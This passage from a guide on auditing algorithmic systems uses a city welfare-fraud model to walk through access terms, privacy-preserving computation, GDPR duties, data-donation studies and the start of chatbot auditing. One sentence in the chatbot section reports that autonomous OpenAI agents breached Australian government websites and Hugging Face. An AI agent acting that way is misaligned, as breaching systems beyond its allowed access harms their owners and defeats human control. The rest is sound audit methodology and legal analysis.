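| "The city will provide relevant data." | The city decides what is relevant after seeing the question | An annex lists the fields, period and number of records |
| "Questions outside the agreed scope require a new agreement." | The audit stops as soon as it finds something | A gap automatically opens the second stage |
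| "The auditor will delete all data when the analysis ends." | The evidence disappears before anyone disputes the findings | The auditor deletes its copy three months after publication, and an independent body keeps another |
| "Publication requires the city's written approval." | The city can block the report by not replying | The city has ten working days to report errors, after which the auditor may publish |
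| "The city may end access at any time for security reasons." | The city can stop an audit that is going badly | The city gives written reasons, an independent person reviews them, and the auditor may publish what it has found |
| "The terms of this agreement are confidential." | Readers can't tell how limited the audit was | The agreement appears with the report |

The auditor should resist the last clause most strongly. OpenAI agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the scope and main terms of their access, so outsiders can judge how narrow it was. An auditor may reasonably accept some other restrictions to get access, if the report can disclose them. If the city insists on both a veto over publication and secrecy about the terms, the auditor should decline, because the city could suppress an unfavourable finding and still tell claimants that independent auditors had examined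 its model.

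## Computing audit results without showing the auditor the records

Some auditees will refuse to hand over even a two-field table, and some data, such as a statistics office's records of ethnicity, may not lawfully leave the body that holds them. Four techniques may still let an auditor get the result of a calculation on such records without reading them.

| Technique | What it hides, and from whom | Main cost | What it fails to prove |
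|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Each person's record, from anyone who reads the results | Less precise figures for small groups | That the totals were right before the noise |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each body's records, from the other body and the auditor | Matching records across two bodies | That either body entered true records |
| Protected hardware | Model, test and records, from everyone outside a sealed computer | Slower and dearer computing | That the records are true |
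| Zero-knowledge proofs | The model, and sometimes the records, from the auditor | Heavy computing for large models | That the tested cases resemble real ones |

### Differential privacy

With differential privacy, the city adds a random number to each total before releasing it. Zaccour and colleagues list LinkedIn, Meta, Apple and the US Census Bureau among the method's users.

With a privacy budget of ε, adding one person's record to the city's data or removing it can multiply or divide the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. Suppose a neighbour knows the model's result for everyone else and thinks there is a 10% chance that it flagged a particular claimant. After seeing the noisy number of flags, the neighbour could raise that estimate to at most 15.5%.

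One person can change a count by no more than 1, so the standard method draws noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 people at an ε of 0.5. In an audit with 1,770 people per group, it works like this:

1. The model flags 230 people born outside the EU (13.0%) and 177 others (10.0%).
2. The city's computer draws a separate random number for each count, say +3 and −2, and releases 233 and 175.
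3. The auditor calculates rates of 13.2% and 9.9%, a gap of 3.3 points instead of 3.0.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points in each rate and 0.23 points in the gap. The sampling error in the gap is about 1.1 points, so the noise hardly matters, and adding 75 people to each group would offset it. But in a group of 50, the same noise amounts to 5.7 points.

Each further question about the same people uses more of the privacy budget, because the values of ε add up. Twenty questions at 0.5 each would bring the total to 10, and the factor of 1.65 would grow to about 22,000. If the city instead divided a total of 0.5 among the 20 questions, the noise in each count would rise to about 57 people. In a group of 1,770, that is 3.2 percentage points, more than the gap the auditor is looking for.

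Counting claimants in each of 20 separate districts uses no more of the privacy budget than a single count, since each claimant lives in only one district. Repeating a question also uses no extra budget if the city stores the noisy answer and gives it again. If the city drew new noise each time, a reader could ask 100 times and average the answers to remove most of the noise. The auditor should list the questions in advance and use most of the budget on the main one.

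Differential privacy doesn't ensure that the city counted correctly, and in small groups the noise can hide a false count. To hide a 3-point gap in a group of 1,770, the city would have to remove about 53 flags. The chance of random noise that large is less than one in 100 billion, so the city couldn't blame the noise if someone found the discrepancy. In a group of 50, the city would only have to remove two flags, which could easily pass for noise.

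### Trials of remote analysis

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann proposed in 2023 that social media platforms build such protections into a permanent service for auditors. The auditor would choose content, such as a job advertisement, and an audience whose make-up the auditor knows. The platform would calculate its algorithm's relevance score for each person and return only noisy totals for each group. According to Zaccour and colleagues' summary of the research, the noise doesn't greatly reduce statistical confidence if the auditor uses a larger audience and represents the groups equally. The figures for the welfare case are consistent with this.

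The Christchurch Call has tried remote analysis on working recommender systems. It is a partnership of governments and technology companies, founded after the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand. It began the project in 2022 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, and the platforms LinkedIn and Dailymotion took part. With OpenMined's software, a researcher writes a program using invented data in the same format as the real data. The platform reviews the program, runs it on the real data and releases the result.

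Running the auditor's programs inside the company keeps users' records there, but the company still chooses the data and can reject any program. The access agreement should therefore list the permitted reasons for rejecting a program and let the auditor publish every rejection.

### Secure multi-party computation

With secure multi-party computation, two or more bodies calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose the city knows whom the model flagged and a statistics office knows claimants' ethnicity. They could measure the gap as follows:

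1. Both put the same claimants in the same order, using codes that each can work out from its own records.
2. The city splits every flag into two random-looking numbers. On a counter that returns to 0 after 999, a flag of 1 might become 738 and 263, which add up to 1,001 and so show as 1. The city keeps one number and sends the other to the office.
3. The office splits its data in the same way, using 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else.
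4. For each claimant, the two computers multiply the flag by the ethnicity value, which gives 1 only for a flagged member of the minority. To do this, they exchange numbers that they have masked with other random numbers.
5. Each computer adds up its share of the products. The two bodies combine only these final shares, which reveals how many members of the minority the model flagged.

A real system uses a much larger counter. The city's number for any one claimant's ethnicity could be any value in the counter's range, so the city learns nothing from it. If the two bodies pooled their numbers, they could reconstruct every record, so the method protects claimants only while at least one body is honest.

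The bodies can go further and reveal only the gap between the two flag rates. The auditor should still ask for both rates. If a group is small, the bodies should also add noise, because an exact result can expose people even if it was computed secretly.

Researchers have proposed using this technique to protect sensitive attributes in fairness work since at least 2018, when Kilbertus and colleagues published their scheme. As Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) describe it in *OATH*, people sent a company their ordinary data openly but split their sensitive attribute between the company and a regulator. The company and the regulator then trained a fair model together, and the regulator could later check whether the company's decisions matched that model. A newer scheme first certifies a model and then uses joint computation for every decision. Franzese and colleagues object that this scales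 badly because each client has to take part, and that its developers published no running times.

A parity audit is much easier than either of these, because nobody has to train or run a model. It takes about 60,000 multiplications, which ordinary computers should complete in seconds. Matching the claimants and agreeing the legal terms would take far longer. The city could more simply send coded flags to the statistics office, which would count them. Joint computation is worth the extra work only if the office is not allowed to see the flags, or if claimants have good reason to fear what it might do with them.

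### Protected hardware

Many modern processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, showing which software is running there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when its provider and the auditor don't trust each other. In their design, the auditor supplies the test data. In the welfare case, the city would load its own records:

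1. The sealed computer starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs an attestation covering both.
2. The city and the auditor check the signature. The city then encrypts its model and records with the key, and the auditor encrypts the test program.
3. The computer runs the program and releases one combined result.
4. The chip signs a second attestation, which links digital fingerprints of the model, program and data to the result. The computer publishes it in a public log.

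Anyone who uses the model later can ask for an attestation that it is the model from the log, which would show whether the auditee replaced it after the audit.

The city also can't read the auditor's program, so it can't prepare for the test. But a hidden program could release a claimant's record instead of a total. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor and a regulator agree on the program beforehand, and the city could reasonably insist on the same arrangement.

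Their prototype ran Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in a sealed area of an Amazon cloud server. It processed 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics processor processed 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the sealed version cost about 48 times as much. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, although other settings also differed. The researchers expect an overhead of only about five times with graphics processors that support sealed computing.

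If the city's fraud model were a language model of this size, processing 3,540 files of 1,050 tokens each would cost about $216 and take 23 days. Most fraud models are far smaller and would finish within minutes, so a city has little reason to reject this technique as too slow.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker's master keys, its built-in software and its chips' resistance to attacks that infer secrets from their behaviour (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Researchers have repeatedly broken into such sealed areas. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But each extra machine holds another copy of the records, and one faulty design would be enough to leak them. For 60,000 welfare files, a single well-maintained machine that holds only the necessary fields is the better choice.

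### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In an audit, the auditee first publishes a commitment to its model, which is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the model but would no longer match it if anyone changed the model. The auditee then proves a statement such as "the model behind this commitment flags these two groups at rates less than 3 points apart".

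To prove that a result is correct without showing the auditor the records, the auditee's computer turns the calculation into a long list of equations about hidden numbers. The auditor's computer tests random combinations of these equations. If the calculation is false, at least one equation fails, and a random combination will almost certainly fail too.

#### Proving a parity gap

The OATH system of Franzese and colleagues applies this to the decisions that a company makes about its clients:

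1. **Certification.** The company proves that its model meets a fairness limit on data of its own choosing. This took between 10 and 157 seconds in tests on five datasets.
2. **Decisions.** The company and the client sign each query and answer. The client sends the auditor a fingerprint of both, which reveals nothing about their content. This adds about a quarter of a second.
3. **Audit.** The company proves that the gap across all its recorded decisions is below the limit. For a random sample from each group, it also proves that the certified model gave the answer and that the record matches the client's fingerprint. With 7,600 such checks, this took about 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) on a laptop.

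If the company falsifies the gap by an amount d, its probability of escaping detection is at most (1 − d/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of checks per group. With 3,800 checks per group, a company that shifted the gap by 1 point would have at most about a five-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. An auditor would need only about 200 checks per group to have a 95% chance of exposing a city that hid a 3-point gap. Those checks would take the laptop four to five minutes.

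The city couldn't use OATH to audit last year's flags, because claimants would have had to send the auditor their fingerprints when the model scored them. OATH also needs each file to contain the sensitive attribute, so it doesn't help if the city has never recorded ethnicity. It suits a new system whose designers plan for audits from the start.

An older system, FairProof, instead proves that the model treats a particular person like similar people in other groups. Franzese and colleagues report that it needs almost four minutes per decision for a network with only 130 parameters. They estimate that for a million decisions by a network with 42.5 million parameters, OATH would take about 115 days of computing, while proving every decision separately would take 17 years.

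*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this burden by not running the model. It calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's parameters and population statistics, such as each group's average income. It proved such a limit for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. However, the true gap may be well below the limit, so a model could fail this test and still flag both groups equally. The proof also can't show how often the model flagged real claimants, which the welfare audit is meant to measure.

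#### Proving which model gave an answer

Another kind of proof shows only that a particular model produced a particular answer. An auditor could calculate the gap from such answers without worrying that the auditee had faked them. The auditor would still need the claimants' files used as inputs, so this kind of proof hides only the model.

These proofs have recently become much faster for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one run of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a check that needs less computation, in which committing to a whole run takes 5.8 milliseconds. But this check reveals some of the model's parameters to the person checking, so the auditee loses part of the secrecy it wanted.

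Researchers from Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve in November 2026 and describe it in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. *Sable* (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per active parameter and token at about a fiftieth of zkLLM's, although FlashProve ran on newer hardware.

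If the city's fraud model were that large, proving 3,540 answers of about 1,000 tokens each would take nine hours on one processor. The auditor would then need 17 hours to check the proofs, which would fill 66 gigabytes. This would be practical for an audit but not for everyday use, because proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing it.

Song raises the more basic objection that FlashProve and similar systems prove the behaviour of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while companies normally run a faster version that rounds differently. The two versions can give different answers, especially when the input is long or two possible answers are almost equally likely. For a claimant whose score is close to the cut-off, the proof might therefore describe a different decision from the one the city made.

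Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, examines the version that the company actually runs, but proves only a random sample of the calculations. With its standard settings, a provider could falsify just under half of an answer's tokens and still pass. These settings are enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but they don't protect a parity audit, where changing the single word "flagged" in a 50-token answer reverses the result. Lowering the share that could be falsified to a tenth of the tokens would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive and would still allow that change.

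### When the auditee enters false data

All four techniques calculate correctly with whatever data they receive. If the city changed 270 flags or left out troublesome districts before encrypting its records, it would get a valid proof or attestation of a false result. Encryption can make such fraud harder to notice, because the auditor can't look through the records for anything odd.

A city could also build a model that behaves well only on the test cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* examined nine schemes for proving a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to this if the auditee knew the test data beforehand. The remedy is to draw fresh test cases after the auditee has committed to its model. The city already knows last year's files, so testing on them can't show how the model will treat future claimants. To test that, the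 auditor would need files from people who apply after the city has committed to its model.

Auditors can use several checks against false or selected records:

- **Commit early.** The city publishes a fingerprint of each day's flags before anyone has announced an audit. It can then no longer change old flags unnoticed, although it could still have recorded them wrongly.
- **Compare with outside figures.** The number of claimants should match the number of benefit payments, and the number of flags should match the fraud investigators' workload.
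- **Let claimants check.** Once an investigation is over, the city sends each claimant a code for looking up the result it recorded for them. If only 2% of claimants did so, there would be a better than 99% chance that at least one of 270 falsified records came to light.
- **Open some records.** The auditor compares randomly chosen rows with the original files, as in the access plan for the welfare audit.

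The last check is the strongest because it tests the data against documents that the city created for another purpose. The four techniques can reduce the number of files an auditor reads from 60,000 to a few hundred, but if they replace inspection completely, the auditor has to take the auditee's data on trust.

### Why the GDPR still applies

Data protection law applies to encrypted computation on personal data, although auditees sometimes describe it as if it did not. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including altering, combining, using and erasing them. Encrypting a claimant's file is therefore processing, and so is counting flags inside a sealed computer. The files remain personal data for the city throughout, because it holds the originals.

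The city therefore has the same duties as in any other audit that uses its records. In a joint computation, the statistics office also needs its own legal basis.

The position is less clear for a computer centre that holds only one of the two random-looking numbers for each claimant. Under the *SRB* judgment, the numbers it holds may not be personal data for the centre if it has no realistic way of getting the others. It is also uncertain whether the city could use such a centre for ethnicity data under the ban on sharing in Article 4a of the AI Act, because each number reveals nothing by itself but is still derived from the data.

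An audit should use only the data it needs, even when that data is encrypted. A sealed computer that needs two fields per claimant should receive only those two, because a flaw in the hardware could expose any others it holds.

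## Auditing without the company's cooperation

If a company refuses all access, an auditor can gather evidence from outside by running fake accounts, copying public web pages, asking people to share their own data or rebuilding the model. Ausloos and Veale (2020), in *Researching with Data Rights*, point out that collecting data through a company's users doesn't depend on the company's goodwill and shows in detail what individuals experience, but may not give an overall picture. This method also makes the auditor responsible for all the personal data collected.

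### Duties that fall on the auditor alone

An auditor that collects personal data without the company's help is the only controller of that collection. It needs its own legal basis and often an impact assessment, and it must answer people who ask what data it holds about them. If the data leaks, the auditor must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

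The auditor owes these duties to bystanders too, such as friends whose posts appear in a volunteer's social media feed. The volunteer can't consent for them, so the auditor needs another legal ground, usually legitimate interests or a public task, and an Article 9 exception if the posts reveal someone's health or political opinions. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public", which may include a politician's public post but is unlikely to cover a message to 100 friends.

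The auditor must also inform bystanders unless an exemption applies. The auditor often has no contact details for them, and under Article 11 of the GDPR a controller needn't collect extra data just to identify people. A public notice may then be enough. The simplest way to limit all these duties is to discard bystanders' data before it reaches the auditor.

Breaking a platform's terms of service can lead to a lawsuit or a blocked account, but it doesn't in itself breach the GDPR.

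### Invented accounts

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Datta, Tschantz and Datta used invented users to test whether Google showed men and women different job advertisements:

1. They started 1,000 automated browsers with no browsing history.
2. They set the user's sex to male in half of them and female in the other half, at random.
3. They had every browser visit the same employment websites.
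4. They then had each browser open a news site and record the advertisements there.

Google showed a coaching service's advertisements for jobs paying over $200,000 to simulated male users 1,852 times and to simulated female users 318 times. The researchers couldn't tell from outside the company whether Google, the advertiser or competition from other advertisers had caused the difference.

This experiment collected hardly any personal data, because the advertisements came from companies. On a social network, the same accounts would see real people's posts and might receive messages from them. The auditor should program the accounts to save only the item being tested, such as an advertisement's text and sponsor, and never to contact anyone. Ausloos and Veale warn that bots posing as real users can be legally and ethically contentious.

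The method doesn't suit the welfare model. To get a score, the auditor would have to submit false benefit claims to the city, which could be fraud.

### Scraping public pages

In *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018), Chen, Ma and colleagues scraped three US websites where recruiters search for job candidates, using a program to copy the pages. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 cities, recorded the order of the results, which covered about 855,000 candidates, and inferred each candidate's sex from their first name. They then compared men and women whose visible profiles were otherwise similar, and found a slight disadvantage for women.

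An auditor who repeated this study in the EU would become the controller of all those people's data, even though the data is public. In 2019, the Polish data protection authority fined the company Bisnode about €220,000 for failing to inform millions of business owners whose details it took from public registers. Bisnode had emailed the owners whose email addresses it held and put a notice on its website for the rest, arguing that writing to everyone would cost too much. The authority rejected this because the company also held postal addresses and phone numbers. Of the roughly 90,000 people who received the email, more than 12,000 objected to the use of their data.

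A research team has a better claim than Bisnode to the exemption for disproportionate effort, because Bisnode was selling the data. The team can strengthen its claim by never saving contact details. In the job-search study, the scraper could infer each candidate's probable sex from their first name, discard the name, photograph and link, and write only the probable sex, rank and years of experience to disk. The auditor should also use the earlier sample-size formula to limit the number of profiles, allowing for candidates who appear in several searches.

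Using a platform's official data interface may carry less legal risk, but the auditor then depends on what the platform supplies. Ausloos and Veale note that Twitter's public interfaces gave researchers at most 1% of public tweets, and that this sample was systematically skewed.

### Data donated by users

Volunteers can install a browser extension that copies what a platform shows them and sends it to the auditor. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, began studying Instagram this way in 2020 and eventually had about 1,500 volunteers:

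1. The volunteers installed the extension and followed some of the professional content creators in the study.
2. The extension opened Instagram at regular intervals and recorded which posts appeared at the top of each volunteer's feed.
3. The researchers separately collected everything the creators had posted, and used software to identify pictures of women in bikinis or underwear and bare-chested men.
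4. They compared how often the creators posted such pictures with how often Instagram showed them.

In the first results, from 26 volunteers and 37 creators, such pictures appeared in 21% of the creators' posts but in 30% of the posts Instagram showed the volunteers. With so few volunteers, this was better evidence that Instagram favoured these pictures than of how much it favoured them.

A volunteer's feed also contains posts by friends. If 1,500 volunteers each followed 200 other accounts, with no overlap, the extension could collect posts by 300,000 bystanders. The auditor can prevent this by giving the extension a list of the creators and having it discard all other posts before they leave the volunteer's computer. The extension should also remove comments, because they name people who have nothing to do with the study.

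### Facebook's disputes with two auditors

In 2021 Facebook, which owns Instagram, objected on privacy grounds to the work of both AlgorithmWatch and New York University's Ad Observatory. The Ad Observatory's browser extension copied the advertisements that Facebook showed to volunteers and Facebook's explanation of why it had targeted them. The project had more than 6,500 volunteers in October 2020, when Facebook told the researchers to close it and delete the data. The researchers continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts.

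Facebook objected that the extension collected usernames and profile links of people who had never agreed to take part. It said it had acted in line with the privacy programme that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered it to adopt. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook itself displayed on their advertisements. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect friends' posts.

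Two days after the ban, a senior FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". The letter undermined Facebook's main legal excuse, but it didn't settle whether the extension protected privacy well enough.

In the Instagram dispute, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch in May 2021 that the project broke its terms, and also the GDPR, because it collected data from users who hadn't agreed. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival, as anyone could check in its published code. It took Facebook's mention of "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue, and ended the project in July. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted the research to continue within its terms.

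Facebook had a point, because receiving someone's data counts as processing even if the server deletes it a second later. But the GDPR doesn't always require consent, and AlgorithmWatch could have argued that its legitimate interest in the research outweighed such a brief intrusion. Filtering the data in the volunteers' browsers would have avoided most of the argument. The European Data Protection Supervisor had warned in 2020 that powerful companies shouldn't misuse data protection duties to escape transparency and accountability.

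The Digital Services Act now gives researchers more legal support against large platforms by entitling those who qualify to publicly accessible data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because its terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data. The Act's protection is less clear for research that uses browser extensions, because a volunteer's personal feed isn't publicly accessible.

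### Access and portability requests

People can also ask a company for their own data and pass it on to an auditor. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to a free copy of their personal data, normally within a month, although the company can take two more months for complex requests. Article 20 gives them a right to portability, which lets them get a copy in a format that other software can read.

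The right to data portability is narrower than the right of access. It applies only to data that people have provided, including by using a service, and only if the controller relies on consent or a contract. It doesn't cover conclusions the company draws about them, such as a fraud score. Claimants in the welfare case couldn't use it, because the city relies on its public task.

For *Promises and Pitfalls of Social Media Data Donations*, Van Driel, Giachanou and colleagues (2022) collected 110 Instagram data packages from 102 adolescents, who had downloaded these copies of their data from the platform. Such a package can contain years of private messages from friends. Dutch researchers have since developed Port, a program that opens the package on the participant's own device, extracts only the fields the study needs and sends them only if the participant agrees.

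Access requests can reveal more about how a company treats people. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns and colleagues used them to study Uber's pay in Britain, which has kept the same right. Their data covered 258 drivers and 1.5 million trips. After Uber introduced a new pricing system in 2023, its typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. An auditor planning a similar study could proceed as follows:

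1. Write a request that names the exact fields the audit needs, and test it with a few people.
2. Have each participant send it to the company and keep proof of the date.
3. Help participants challenge incomplete replies.
4. Remove other people's data on the participant's device before collecting the file.
5. Check whether different participants received the same fields for the same period.

Trip records used to study taxi drivers' pay also contain data about passengers, who aren't the subject of the study. The auditor needs each trip's distance, duration, fare and driver's pay, but not the addresses, which could show where a passenger lives or that they visited a clinic.

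This method is a poor way to measure the gap in flag rates in the welfare case. If 5% of the 9,000 claimants born outside the EU took part, the auditor would have 450 people, and comparing them with 450 others would give only about a 29% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. Flagged people also have more reason to take part. If they were twice as likely as unflagged people to do so in both groups, the measured flag rates would be about 18% and 23%, and a 3-point gap would look like almost 5 points. The city might also withhold flags during fraud investigations if national law allows it.

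### How Uber and Ola drivers got their data

Courts can enforce access requests when a company resists, as cases in Amsterdam show. Six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies in 2023 to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some automated decisions.

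Four other drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't demonstrated meaningful human involvement in the decision. Uber hadn't heard the drivers' side, or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

In 2021 a lower court rejected Uber's argument that the access requests were an abuse because the drivers also wanted evidence about their employment. The proceedings took nearly three years, and the drivers then had to return to court, which ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully with the judgment on deactivations. An auditor with a one-year budget can't count on getting such data in time.

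### Explanations, trade secrets and abusive requests

In Case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough. A company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

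Such explanations could be very useful to auditors. If the city told a claimant that the model wouldn't have flagged them had they been born in the EU, auditors would have the result of a paired test on a real file. However, the right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The court has read this to include a score that someone else relies on heavily, but the city could argue that a flag only prompts a caseworker to open a file.

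The judgment also limits how companies can use trade secrets to refuse access. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. An auditor still has no right to see the model, but a participant can challenge a blanket refusal.

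The court has also considered people's reasons for requesting data. In 2023, it held that a patient could demand a free first copy of his records from his dentist without giving reasons, even if he wanted them for a compensation claim. *Brillen Rottler* (Case C-526/24) concerned a man who subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and requested his data 13 days later. According to Mondaq's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*, the company refused, citing public information that he systematically made such requests to obtain compensation. He then claimed €1,000.

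The EU Court of Justice ruled that even a first request for access can be excessive. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* explains that the controller must show that the person made the request to create the conditions for compensation artificially, and not to learn how their data is used and check that the use is lawful. According to another analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, few other requests are likely to come with such clear evidence of abuse.

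An audit request should pass this test, because someone who asks whether a model discriminates against them is checking whether the use of their data is lawful. Participants should state this purpose in their letters. They shouldn't offer to withdraw a request in return for money, and the auditor shouldn't pay them a share of any compensation.

### Proposed limits on the right of access

The Digital Omnibus would change Article 12(5) of the GDPR, which lets controllers charge for a request or refuse it if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission and the Council of the EU want to define abuse differently. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the Council's draft of June 2026, set out in its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

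| | Commission's proposal | Council's June draft |
|---|---|---|
| New ground for refusal | The person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data | The controller can demonstrate an abusive intention |
| Rights affected | Access only | All requests under the GDPR's individual rights |
| Proof required | Reasonable grounds to believe that the request is excessive | Proof of abuse that takes account of all relevant circumstances |
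| Examples of abuse | Provoking a refusal to claim compensation, or offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit | Also intending to harm court proceedings or to burden public authorities |

The member states kept negotiating before the Council of the EU announced its final position in October, so details may have changed. Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

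The Commission presents the Omnibus as a way to simplify the rules and make companies more competitive. It expects the whole package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It argues that access requests should be easier to refuse because a controller can't readily prove what someone intends to do with their data. This is a real difficulty for a small shop facing someone who pursues compensation claims for profit, but after *Brillen Rottler* the shop can already refuse if it has good evidence.

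The European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) commissioned a study of the proposed rules' likely effects because the Commission hadn't carried out an impact assessment. Turki reports that the researchers applied them to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that employers could resist more requests by arguing that workers wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might then need to make more precise requests or use a lawyer to get information their employer already held.

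EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, also objects that controllers could refuse, delay or charge for requests by alleging abuse. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, expects the narrower right to create legal uncertainty that hurts small businesses more than large ones. Rather than narrowing the right, *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, published by the German foundation FES, recommends making it easier for workers' representatives to act on workers' behalf.

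ETUI's prediction may not come true. Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification* calls the practical effect speculative, since a request would still have to be manifestly unfounded or excessive for a company to refuse it. But a company with a plausible reason to refuse can delay an audit for years, even if it loses in court. The Commission's wording makes this risk greater for auditors, because "purposes other than the protection of their data" could describe research, journalism or a pay dispute.

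The Council's draft is narrower, but its example of burdening public authorities could affect the welfare case. If 900 claimants sent identical letters on the same day, the city might call it a campaign to disrupt its work. The auditor should keep the requests short, spread them over several weeks and record why each field matters. The draft would also let data protection authorities charge for or refuse complaints if they could show an abusive intention.

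### Rebuilding a model from its rules

An auditor who obtains a model's rules can test it without collecting anyone's data. La Quadrature du Net's copy of the French family benefit fund's model, mentioned earlier, is an example. The fund uses the model's scores to choose households for checks and calculates more than 13 million of them a month. The group worked as follows:

1. It requested the source code under freedom-of-information law. The fund withheld the current version but released two older ones, used between 2010 and 2018.
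2. It turned the released code into a working copy of the model.
3. It invented typical households and calculated their scores.
4. It changed their circumstances and observed how the scores moved.

The results, published in 2023, showed that a low income, unemployment and reliance on minimum benefits raised a household's score. The fund defended the model as a tool for finding payment errors and said that staff carried out the checks. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

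The auditor could run a copy of the model on anonymous survey data that represent the population to estimate how often the model selects real members of each group. Invented households can't provide this estimate. Mistakes in the copy can distort the result, and the current model may differ from the released versions.

In the welfare case, the auditor could check a rebuilt model with a few access requests. Suppose 50 claimants obtained their data and scores from the city, and each ran the rebuilt model on their own computer. They would only need to tell the auditor whether its score matched the city's, so the auditor would not see any benefit files. If all 50 scores matched, and the participants were typical of claimants, the auditor could be 95% confident that the rebuilt model gives the same score as the city's model for at least 94% of claimants.

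## Auditing chatbots and general-purpose AI models

An auditor testing a chatbot can invent the questions, so the inputs need not describe any real person, whereas measuring the gap in the welfare case required records about real claimants. But a chatbot's results are harder to judge than the fraud model's, which either flags a file or doesn't. A chatbot accepts any text, may answer the same question differently each time, and writes prose that somebody has to assess.

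Suppose the city also runs a chatbot that advises claimants about benefits. It uses a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) rented from a developer. An auditor might ask how often the chatbot gives wrong deadlines, or whether it reveals one claimant's details to another.

Personal data can still reach the auditor through the chatbot's answers. The model may repeat details about people from its training data, and if the chatbot can look up benefit files, an invented question may retrieve a real claimant's payment details. An auditor who studies logs of real conversations will also find whatever users typed about themselves and others.

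The city can test look-ups safely by connecting a copy of the chatbot to a database of invented claimants. If every invented file contains a unique code, a text search will find any leak that includes the code. The copy needs the same permissions as the live system, because the auditor may be looking for a mistake in those permissions. Two volunteers can then check the live system by trying to obtain each other's data. Testing on a separate copy matters most for agents that can act on their own. Goyal and colleagues mention that autonomous OpenAI agents breached Australian government websites as well as Hugging Face.

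### Ruling out rare failures

An auditor looking for a rare failure needs many more answers than an auditor comparing flag rates. If a chatbot fails in a fraction p of its answers, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. An auditor who sees no failure in n answers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

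Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers with no failures. With only 10,000 answers, the auditor would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures even if the rate were one in 10,000. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still reach the same conclusion would need to plan for about 47,400 answers from the start.

The rule applies to the kind of questions the auditor drew. Asking 300 questions 100 times each also produces 30,000 answers, but provides little information about questions outside those 300. If the chatbot always fails on one question in 1,000, the auditor has about a 74% chance of asking none of the questions it fails on, however often each question is repeated.

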